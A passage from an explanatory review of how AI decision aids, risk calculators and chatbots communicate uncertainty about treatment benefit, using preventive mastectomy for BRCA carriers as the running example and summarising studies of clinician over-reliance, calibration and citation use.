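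The actors played an accountant and an archaeologist, with instructions not to be too emotional. A frightened patient with less education would be a harder test. The researchers planned to report on real consultations in a separate paper.

### What should count as success

GET FACTS treated a change in the inclination to have surgery as one of its two main outcomes, which is defensible. If many women choose an operation because they overestimate its benefit, correcting the mistake should reduce the number who choose it. An unchanged rate would suggest that the correction did not affect their decisions.

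A surgery rate cannot show whether the right women are having surgery. Suppose 100 women are considering removal of a healthy breast and, given their values and the facts, the operation is worthwhile for only 50 of them. Without a decision aid, 15 women in each group of 50 have the operation. With a good aid, 25 of those for whom it is worthwhile have it, and 5 of the others do. The rate is 30% in both cases, although 20 women have made a different and better choice with the aid.

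Targeting the rate can also do harm. Boughey and colleagues advise against publishing surgeons' rates of this operation as a measure of quality, because surgeons might then refuse patients who have good reasons to want it. They accept that hospitals could use the rates internally to identify surgeons whose own preferences are driving them. Surgeons who advise against the operation also need to discuss it properly. In a survey in Georgia and Los Angeles by Katz and colleagues, which The ASCO Post reported, the most dissatisfied women were those whose surgeon had recommended against it without such a discussion.

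A better test is whether patients make informed choices that fit their values, which the Cochrane reviewers and Crew and colleagues tried to measure. This is the right aim for preventive surgery, because women with the same risk can reasonably choose differently. Krassuski and colleagues also require the patient to act on her choice before they call a decision effective. The measures are cruder than the aim. Someone has to decide how many correct answers make a patient "informed", and a woman asked about her values after choosing surgery may adjust her answers to match.

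Most measures of knowledge also don't test whether patients know how good the evidence is. A carrier who knows how many cancers mastectomy prevents could pass such a test without knowing that its effect on survival is much less certain. Lower decisional conflict is an even less reliable sign of success. Accurate information about weak evidence might make a patient feel less sure, and a program that overstates the evidence could make her feel at ease with a mistake. About a quarter of the Korean patients preferred a passive role, so a fall in the number who leave the choice to their clinician is not an improvement for everyone.

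A trial could avoid several of these problems by asking women, before they see any estimate, how many operations they would accept to prevent one cancer, and how much they value relief from worry or a symmetrical chest. Afterwards, the researchers would test whether each woman knows how surgery affects survival and how certain that effect is. If the software works, surgery should become more common among women whose answers favour it and less common among the rest, whatever happens to the total number of operations. Even that result would not show whether the women got what they hoped for. According to New Zealand Doctor, none of the 209 trials in the Cochrane review measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, so it is unknown whether women who choose mastectomy for peace of mind are more likely to find it if they used an aid.

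## How clinicians use AI advice when its uncertainty is shown

Clinicians usually decide how far to trust an AI estimate before the patient hears it. Developers who show clinicians the uncertainty hope they will rely less on uncertain estimates. This should reduce over-reliance, which means following the software's advice when it is wrong.

Suppose a program reads scans correctly 95% of the time when it shows high confidence and 60% when it shows low confidence, and half of the scans fall into each group. A doctor working alone is right 80% of the time in both groups. Someone who always followed the program would be right on 77.5% of scans. A doctor who followed it only when its confidence was high, and otherwise relied on their own reading, would be right on 87.5%, which is better than either alone.

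The gain depends on the doctor being better than the program at reading the uncertain scans. If those scans are also hard for people, and the doctor is right on only 55% of them, ignoring the program there lowers overall accuracy from 77.5% to 75%. Doctors therefore need both caution and some knowledge that the program lacks.

### Early experiments outside medicine

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the monthly rent of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then showed them a model's prediction and let them revise their estimates. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four groups also saw a curve showing the probability of each possible rent. Depending on the group, the curve was narrow, wide, lopsided or split into two peaks with the prediction in the dip between them.

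McGrath and colleagues found that people who saw a curve showing the prediction's uncertainty ended up closer to the model than people who saw only the number. This was true for curves of any shape, even wide or two-peaked ones, which ought to make people doubt the prediction. The researchers concluded that showing uncertainty can persuade people to agree with a model.

Their evidence is too weak to firmly support that conclusion. Each group had only about 19 people, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (P = 0.07). The groups also did not differ significantly in how far people moved from their first estimates. Everyone had seen a tutorial with example curves, so those who then got no curve may have wondered why. The researchers also counted the model's prediction as the true rent, so they could not test whether following a very uncertain prediction made people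 less accurate.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues did measure accuracy in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), with more encouraging results. They gave 445 online participants short descriptions of individuals and asked them to judge, for example, whether a student would pass a class. People who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty were slightly more accurate than people who saw the prediction alone (P = 0.049), and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment, with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display was a needle or a plot of dots, or whether it showed a single probability or a range.

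The researchers had checked the uncertainty estimates against the correct answers before showing them, and participants learned after every choice whether they had been right. Even with these advantages, which surgeons lack, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI alone, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction. Participants had the same information as the AI, and nearly all of them would have done at least as well by copying its answer every time.

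### High confidence and over-reliance

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found 45 studies, published up to May 2025, in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. Only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was.

Knoery and colleagues (2019) studied the diagnosis of heart attacks from electrocardiograms. Showing clinicians the program's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but they did worse when that certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking. Prinster and colleagues (2024) used chest X-rays. When the AI's certainty was low, explanations of its advice helped experts but not less experienced doctors.

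High AI confidence caused a similar problem in a smaller experiment. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After ten images without help, they saw suggestions from an AI that was right 81% of the time, with more information added at each stage. High confidence scores increased trust but also led clinicians to follow wrong suggestions and made their diagnoses less accurate. When scores were low, clinicians agreed with the AI less and took longer.

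The slower, more sceptical response to low scores is what developers hope for. The response to high scores is harder to interpret, partly because clinicians in the experiment had to enter their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the AI, so agreeing was also less work. The same may be true in a busy clinic. Some errors are also unavoidable even when the advice is good. If a program shows 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, a doctor who always follows it will still be wrong in one case in 20. The danger is much greater if the displayed confidence is higher than the program's real accuracy.

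Explaining the advice doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. Of 13 studies in the review that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Another possible safeguard is to have doctors make their own assessment before they see the AI's, but the only study in the review that compared the two orders found better performance when the advice came first.

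Experience seems to offer some protection against incorrect AI advice. Experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow it, and people less confident in their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. A family doctor who sees one BRCA carrier every few years may therefore be more easily misled by a risk tool than a specialist who sees several a week.

Adam and colleagues (2022), cited by Jackson and colleagues, found in an experiment on emergency decisions that people agreed with the AI more often when it gave instructions than when it described the situation neutrally. Clinicians would probably agree more often with "Recommend mastectomy" than with "surgery is expected to prevent cancer in about 15 of 100 women like her". But the neutral wording leaves more room for women with the same expected benefit to make different choices.

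### Trust and confidence in long-term forecasts

Preventive treatment depends on forecasts that nobody can check for years. In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) studied one such forecast, an AI's prediction of whether a patient would stay stable or decline towards Alzheimer's disease over two years. The AI showed each patient's predicted future as a strip of colours. One version marked uncertainty with a black-or-empty indicator, and the other also made the colours duller where the prediction was less certain.

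The 37 general users, mostly graduate students, trusted each prediction more with the simple indicator than with the graded colours (7.2 against 6.2 out of 10) and were more confident in their own decisions (8.7 against 6.8). When they looked back on each set of cases, however, they rated the AI as more reliable with the graded colours (6.9 against 4.9). Some found the graded version blurred, while others said it stopped them from being overconfident.

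Ten experts in dementia and brain imaging also felt more confident with the simple indicator, but they trusted the graded version more. On trustworthiness, one of four aspects of trust they rated, the graded version averaged 8.2 and the simple one 1.8. The size of this difference may come from how the researchers asked the question. On all four aspects, the two averages add up to exactly 10 and have identical standard deviations, which would happen if each expert had placed a single mark on a line between the two displays. If so, the scores show which display the experts preferred but give little information about how much they trusted either.

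The experts also gave different answers for the same patient in about a third of cases when the display changed. They did not know they were seeing each patient twice. But no expert saw the same display twice, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. (The paper reports 66 pairs of answers, although ten experts judging six patients each should have produced 60.) Every version showed some uncertainty, so the experiment did not test whether showing it is better than leaving it out.

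Trust and confidence are poor substitutes for accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident in their decisions with AI support, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. Junior doctors' confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, and senior doctors' from 3.5 to 3.7. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a display of uncertainty significantly lowered the confidence of 16 hospital professionals planning staff rotas. Confidence ought to fall when a person learns that a forecast is unreliable, so this drop may be a success. The rise in the first study may be a failure, though many developers would judge both results the other way round.

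One of the dementia experts pointed out that "uncertainty is not a proof of validity" and wanted to see how the model performed on data from elsewhere.

### From diagnosis to preventive treatment

Nobody appears to have tested how surgeons or cardiologists respond when an AI shows its uncertainty about the benefit of an irreversible preventive treatment. Of the 45 studies in the 2026 review, 36 were about diagnosis, three about prescribing drugs, three about triage or risk assessment, and one about guidance during surgery. Only two took place in real clinics, one followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and 12 used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had written.

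In decisions about surgery, as in diagnosis, people probably tend to accept advice that looks confident and to agree more readily with an instruction than with a description. The size of these effects could be quite different, though, because surgeons have longer to think and can discuss a case with colleagues.

Clinicians can also check uncertain AI advice more directly in diagnosis than in prevention. A radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the scan again, but a surgeon cannot tell by examining a healthy woman whether a mastectomy would halve her risk of dying of breast cancer or nearly eliminate it. If the estimate is uncertain because the main study recorded only nine deaths, the surgeon's own impression is even less reliable. A surgeon who relies less on the estimate should therefore give more weight to what the patient wants, order another test or wait, rather than rely on intuition.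 A diagnostic experiment cannot show which of these a surgeon would do.

The word "confidence" can be ambiguous. In diagnosis, 90% confidence usually means a 90% chance that the stated diagnosis is right. Next to a prediction of breast cancer, a doctor could read it as a 90% chance of cancer, or as near certainty that the risk is, for example, 15%. A tool for preventive surgery should avoid the word and show the risk and its uncertainty separately.

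### A calculator for preventive drugs

The closest thing to a trial on preventive decisions concerns blood-thinning drugs. People who have had a clot in a vein take these drugs for at least three months, then decide with their doctor whether to stop or continue indefinitely. Continuing lowers the risk of another clot but raises the risk of bleeding. VTE-PREDICT, an online calculator, estimates a patient's five-year risk of each, with and without the drugs.

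In *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, Duijzer, de Winter and colleagues (2024) gave 93 clinicians six invented cases in which guidelines leave the choice open. They randomly assigned 48 clinicians to see the predicted risks from the start. The other 45 decided without the risks, then saw them and decided again. The trial did not test the effect of showing how uncertain the risks are.

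Clinicians chose indefinite treatment in 56% of cases when they were not shown the risks and in 49% when they were. A simple calculation gives a confidence interval for this difference from about 16 percentage points less treatment to 2 points more, but the interval should be wider because each clinician judged several cases. A moderate effect is therefore quite possible.

The clinicians who decided twice changed 35% of their decisions after seeing the calculator's risk estimates. That figure probably overstates the calculator's influence, because showing people new numbers and immediately repeating the question invites them to change their answers. For an 85-year-old woman with a 22% risk of bleeding on the drugs, two-thirds of these clinicians changed their answer. But clinicians who saw her risks from the start chose indefinite treatment almost as often (62%) as those who decided twice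 had before seeing them (66%).

The calculator made a clear difference for one patient, a 72-year-old woman who had had two clots and whose risk of bleeding on the drugs was 15%. Of the clinicians who did not see the calculated risks, 77% chose indefinite treatment for her, compared with 42% of those who did. This result would remain significant after correcting for the testing of six cases. Duijzer and colleagues point out that the calculator counts less serious bleeds, which many clinicians leave out when they judge the risk. Part of the effect may therefore come from a broader definition of harm. A mastectomy tool that counted chronic pain and loss of sensation as well as surgical complications might also change more decisions than one that only refined the risk of cancer.

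The calculator did not increase agreement among clinicians. On average, 67% chose the most popular option when they saw the risks, compared with 76% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody can tell whether the decisions improved, because there was no right answer for these patients. The researchers had also told clinicians to ignore patients' preferences, which should settle many such choices in practice. Continuing the drugs is also a reversible decision, since a patient who regrets it can stop them.

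### Labels that predict who will benefit

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested how physicians respond when an AI is wrong about who benefits from a treatment. They recruited physicians online and showed each one 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether that patient recovered.

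The labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and measure | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
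|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels and still believed them after seeing evidence against them. In the second experiment, they treated an average of 11 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. Treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, yet the physicians rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100 for these patients.

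Following a label can also prevent a doctor from discovering that it is wrong. In the first experiment, physicians left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had almost no untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Surgeons who act on a "high benefit" label would have the same problem and would also wait years for each result. A misleading label, such as a defibrillator score that counts treated rhythms as lives saved, could therefore stay in use for a long time.

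The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. They suspect that physicians would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the researchers had described the AI as experimental, but they did not test this, and the labels gave no indication of uncertainty. Comparing a "high benefit" label alone with one marked "no trial has confirmed this" would be an easy next experiment and very useful for preventive surgery.

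### When software should give no estimate

The best response to uncertainty may sometimes be for software to abstain, giving no estimate or recommendation for a patient. Many tools cannot do this. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) refers to an analysis of four widely cited medical models, none of which could abstain.

In a survey, LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs to imagine an AI that prescribes by itself but refers uncertain cases to a clinician. The survey described two reasons for a referral. In one scenario, the literature supported several treatments but did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the AI had data on too few similar patients.

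When the evidence was balanced, 71% of clinicians wanted to see the competing options with confidence scores, and 15% wanted the patient's data without any recommendation. When the AI lacked knowledge, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted the data without a recommendation, which was the most common choice but not a majority. Some clinicians wrote that they wanted both.

The paper treats the balanced case as chance uncertainty, but that doesn't quite fit. If the literature doesn't favour any one treatment because the trials were small, larger trials could settle the question, so this is knowledge uncertainty too. For preventive surgery, it is more useful to ask whether the answer is unknown to everyone or only unavailable to the program. Nobody knows exactly how many deaths mastectomy prevents, but refusing to discuss the figure would hide the little that studies have found, so the surgeon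 should see the evidence for each choice. If a woman has a rare variant that is missing from the program's data, however, the program should give no figure, because a specialist may know more.

It can be hard to decide whether a risk estimate is too uncertain to show. The GET FACTS tool put the risk for some young BRCA2 carriers above 85%, with an interval from 25% to 98%. Showing no figure would have been better than showing 85% alone, but the interval is still useful because even a 25% risk is far from negligible.

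Software that abstains whenever an interval is wide would withhold useful estimates from patients whose whole interval lies on one side of their treatment threshold. It could also affect some groups much more than others. If a model is less certain about Black patients, as in Riley and colleagues' chemotherapy example, those patients' doctors would go without an estimate more often.

Two-thirds (67%) of clinicians in the survey would not allow AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism for referring uncertain cases. They compared the safety of a calibrated mechanism and an uncalibrated one with having none, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The calibrated mechanism scored 3.7 and the uncalibrated one 2.1, which suggests that they considered an uncalibrated mechanism worse than none. They disagreed on who should decide how uncertain a case must be before the AI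 refers it, but only 5% would leave that to AI companies.

Most respondents worked in a single university hospital system, and they were judging an AI that prescribes on its own rather than one that advises doctors. Their answers show what they want, which may differ from what helps them. A doctor who gets no estimate may look for better evidence or guess.

### What clinicians ask to see first

Clinicians seem to care more about the data behind an AI model than about its uncertainty intervals. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians mainly wanted to know which patients the model was trained on, including how many there were, where they came from and who was left out. The requests for uncertainty bands came from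 the AI experts.

One explanation, as Mingels acknowledges, is that clinicians know less about the technology. But their question is a good one, because the estimated benefit of mastectomy differs between national cohorts by more than its calculated interval suggests. A surgeon who asks where the women lived may therefore learn more about the estimate's reliability than one who looks only at the interval.

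The clinicians also wanted to know how well a model performs in terms they could use. Several found it hard to interpret the area under the curve, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. They preferred to see false positives and false negatives at the point where they would make a decision, and wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on.

Both groups wanted specific warnings about when not to use a model. Mingels cites the misuse of INFLUENCE, a tool that predicts whether breast cancer will return in women who have completed treatment. Researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. Some of the AI experts would prevent such mistakes by blocking predictions for unsuitable patients, but clinicians disagreed about this. One argued that some people in their sixties function like people over 70 or even 80, so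 a doctor should judge whether an age limit applies. Clinicians also worried that people stop reading pop-up warnings. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a survey experiment by Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), mentions a meta-analysis in which physicians overrode about 90% of alerts.

The interviewees preferred to have the information arranged in layers, with a short summary inside the software they already use and more detail for those who want it. They liked the first page of Model Facts, a summary formatted like a drug label, but it lacked details about the patients in the training data. A good reason to keep the first layer short is that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as simply correct or incorrect, as *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns.

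Kim and colleagues randomly varied how much information 420 American physicians received about an imaginary AI tool, and found no effect on their confidence or on how effective they thought the tool was. Physicians trusted the tool slightly less when it advised on prescribing an antidepressant than when it advised on a referral, so they may be warier still of advice about surgery. But the experiment did not test whether the information helped physicians tell a good tool from a bad one, which is the best reason to provide it. An honest description of a weak tool should lower their confidence in it.

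For the surgeon advising the 38-year-old BRCA1 carrier, the first layer could give the expected number of cancers prevented, the countries and years the figure comes from, and a statement that the effect on survival is much less certain. A second layer could show the intervals, the differing results from other cohorts and the small number of deaths, with the methods and original papers below that. The statement about survival has to be in the first layer because a surgeon with a ten-minute consultation may never open the second.

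## How chatbots express uncertainty about treatment benefit

A chatbot composes a new answer to each question, whereas a risk calculator gives the same woman the same figure every time. If the 38-year-old BRCA1 carrier asks a chatbot how much surgery would help her, it may take the figure from a study it has just looked up or a calculator it has run, or it may generate the figure from patterns in its training text. The reply can look the same in all three cases, so she can't tell how much the figure has been checked.

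### Where the figure comes from

A figure is easiest to check when the program has looked it up. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions about cancer drug trials. A language model turns each question into a query on a table of 159 trial records, and the doctor sees the query, the trials it selected and the rule behind the answer. When a question needed facts that the table did not contain, such as what a drug targets, the system found 99.3% of the relevant records. About one in ten of the records it returned for these questions were irrelevant, but a doctor who can see the list can remove them.

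A figure from training comes with no such list. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) tested how accurate these figures are. Three language models read the registered plans of 655 trials and estimated how much the treatment had changed the outcome, with a 90% interval, then repeated the task with the treatment hidden. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 57% less squared error than always guessing the average effect. With the treatment hidden it still had 46% less, so most of its advantage came from the type of patient, the outcome and the design of the trial. Knowing the treatment removed only about a fifth of the remaining error (interval 8% to 31%), and may have removed none for the two smaller models.

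The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because a language model could still guess the type of drug from the rest of the plan 45% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 also reversed its prediction in 86% of cases when Koyun swapped the two groups, so its answers depend on the treatment. But a believable figure can still be largely a guess about what similar trials tend to find. Preventive mastectomy has no such trials, and the training text presumably includes the cohort studies and many websites that quote the most impressive ones.

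### Asking the chatbot how sure it is

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues put 2,522 American medical licensing questions to nine models and asked each to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100 (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). GPT-3.5 typically gave 100 but got about 60% of the answers right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 51% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%.

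Later models are better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 questions each. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for the older GPT-4o. Companies have since replaced these models too, and the full-size GPT-5 was better calibrated than its smaller versions, so current models may well have smaller gaps.

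The gap was smallest for questions about skin (4 points) and largest for "social and preventive medicine" (14 points), where the models were overconfident. This result may not apply to preventive surgery, because the questions were exam questions for medical students. Each subject also had only 100 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of 2 or 3 points by chance.

Good calibration on exams may not carry over to conversation. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* evaluated answers that older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for patients. The models' stated certainty barely correlated with accuracy (0.12 at most), and 88% of the worst errors were stated with high confidence.

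Even a perfectly calibrated score would not tell the BRCA1 carrier how large the benefit is, which is what she most needs to know. On exam questions, the score is the chance that an answer matches the answer key. If a chatbot is 95% sure that mastectomy "reduces deaths from breast cancer", the statement may well be right, but the operation could prevent 2 deaths per 1,000 women or 20. An interval for the benefit has to come from a study or a calculation.

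### Token probabilities

Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. Developers can use the probability of the chosen token as a measure of the model's confidence. When the answer is a single letter, this works much better than asking the model how confident it is. In the same 2024 tests, Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability was higher for the right answer than for the wrong one 71% to 87% of the time.

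Token probabilities are a less reliable measure of confidence when a model answers in sentences. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model gave the first of the phrase's five tokens, "Ant", a very low probability, but the rest were almost inevitable after that, so the average was still 75%. Similarly, a model may give "90%" a high probability in a sentence about mastectomy only because the phrase is common.

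Some companies do not release token probabilities, and *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that these probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on people's preferences. Researchers also disagree about whether token probabilities work better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare the two, even when the answers are identical.

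### Asking the same question several times

Another method is to collect several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement does not reliably show that the answers are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers to each question in several medical tests. On three of the tests, all eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

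The researchers then asked again, supplying evidence against the unanimous answer. The majority answer changed in 14–27% of cases where it had been wrong and 3–6% where it had been right. Challenging an answer therefore helps to expose mistakes, but 73–86% of the wrong answers did not change.

Ren and colleagues explain why getting the same answer repeatedly can mislead. If a patient mentions only a fever, the cause could be flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model trained on far more text about flu may answer "flu" every time. Consistency is also a poor guide to choosing a model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), the more consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes than others with similar medical knowledge. A chatbot trained on many statements that mastectomy saves lives may repeat that claim in ten answers out of ten, although the main matched study of that question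 recorded only nine deaths.

### What the chatbot has not been told

Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring confidence on two models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, while revealing each patient's details in stages. No method did well across all three sets of cases. Stated confidence was the most consistent, and with GPT-4.1 it rose at nearly the same rate as accuracy as more details were revealed, but it was poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses in cases taken from exams.

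They also point out that none of the 27 methods checks whether the patient has said enough. Their own method looks up the usual symptoms of the suspected disease and lists which ones the patient has confirmed, contradicted or not mentioned. A similar method for the BRCA1 carrier would flag that she has not said whether she has an MRI scan every year. The estimated benefit of surgery depends on which scans she would have without it, so a chatbot that doesn't ask could compare surgery with the wrong alternative.

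### Ratings of the evidence

A chatbot could also rate the evidence, as GRADE reviewers do. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether 22 openly available models could grade the evidence for clinical claims on four levels, from high to very low. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical model that used the language models' internal activity did better, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims and failed on new topics.

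The test was hard because about 96% of the graded claims were single sentences from trial reports, and their grades depended on how the trial ranked for risk of bias among the other trials in the collection. Neither a chatbot nor a doctor could infer that ranking from the sentence alone. The result is still a good reason for developers to have the chatbot copy the rating from a published review, such as the "very low" certainty for mastectomy's effect on survival, instead of producing one from memory. It does not show that a chatbot would misjudge a study it was given to read.

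### Citations and the 46 doctors

Many chatbots now cite sources, which should let readers check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin disease. Each physician was given 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

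Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only the AI was right at first, so the AI could have changed the result.

| Starting point and good outcome | Doctor judged a citation supportive | Doctor judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
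| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Trusting a supportive citation was sensible on average. When most of the doctors who rated a question found at least one citation supportive, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when the AI was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the cited passages were often about the right disease or drug but did not establish the claim.

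The lower row of the table contains only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise, though the difference between them is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Cause and effect are less clear because the doctors rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, and those already convinced by the answer may have been readier to see the citations as supporting it. Nobody saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show whether removing them would have made doctors more careful. Some of the improvement in accuracy may also have come from thinking about each question twice.

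A chatbot could make this mistake about mastectomy by writing that surgery saves lives and citing the Danish cohort, in which surgery prevented 94% of breast cancers. The paper is real and on topic, but preventing cancers does not establish that surgery reduces deaths. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic.

Readers also need some knowledge to catch such errors, and patients have less of it than doctors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee family doctors in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Most had encountered invented facts or references, and they checked answers against guidelines and what they already knew, but three still described cases in which an answer had almost swayed them too much.

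### Hedging words

Chatbots mostly express uncertainty with words such as "may" and "likely". Researchers can use a fixed list to convert these words into probabilities, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) does for questions about medical images, but patients do not have the list.

A patient who reads "likely" as "more than 50%" can still be misled, because it may not be clear what is likely. For example, "Surgery is likely to prevent breast cancer" is false if it refers to this woman's next ten years, since surgery would prevent cancer in about 15 of 100 women like her in that time. It is true if it refers to her lifetime, for which the figure is about 65 in 100, or if it means that the operation probably works. Giving a number and a time frame removes most of the ambiguity.

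Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, note that risk communicators commonly put intervals into words. But they know of no work on wording that conveys both how accurate a model is overall and how certain its prediction is for one patient. When a chatbot says "probably", it may be expressing either.

Whether a chatbot expresses doubt in the first person can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal phrase, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. These hedges help only if they appear mainly on the doubtful answers, because a hedge on every reply doesn't help a patient tell which ones to check.

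### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

Villavicencio and colleagues also tested how finely a chatbot should mark its uncertainty. They randomly assigned 192 American graduates without medical jobs to four groups and gave everyone the same eight AI answers to hard medical questions, four of them wrong. One group saw the answers with no uncertainty marked, and another saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

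| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Showing uncertainty did not make people significantly more accurate. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because most of the text was unshaded and so looked safe. People who saw a score for each step were less confident in their own answers, but they clicked on links about 43% less and searched the web about 28% less than people who saw no uncertainty.

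Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. This helps only if the scores are reliable, but they were the language model's own estimates, and accuracy did not improve. A patient who studies the diagram instead of consulting a second source has checked less, even if it feels thorough. The three displays also used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effects of the method or the design.

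### Follow-up questions and values

One advantage of a chatbot over a leaflet is that the patient can reply. Sivaprasad and Reiter looked at feedback from 37 patients who had used a British calculator that estimates the chance of having a baby after fertility treatment. About a quarter said they did not understand their result. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic the calculator had not asked about. A chatbot could answer that if it had a description of the calculator and the people whose data went into it, but without one it might invent an adjustment to the prediction.

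A chatbot could also ask the patient what matters to her, which would help it decide whether to show the interval around the benefit. If she mainly wants to stop worrying, the conversation should turn to whether yearly scans would leave her anxious. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues) describes a study in which patients considering a knee replacement saw generative AI as one more source that could help them decide according to their values. This shows that patients are open to using AI this way, but not that it improves their decisions.

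Patients' questions don't read like medical records, however. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 fairly small open models on the same clinical facts written in different styles. Accuracy was 63.5% with a clinician's style and 53–55% with a patient's. The larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy fell about as much. The largest had 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than leading chatbots probably have, so the drop may be smaller in the tools most patients use. Developers should still test a chatbot with questions in patients' own words.

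### Steering without a false statement

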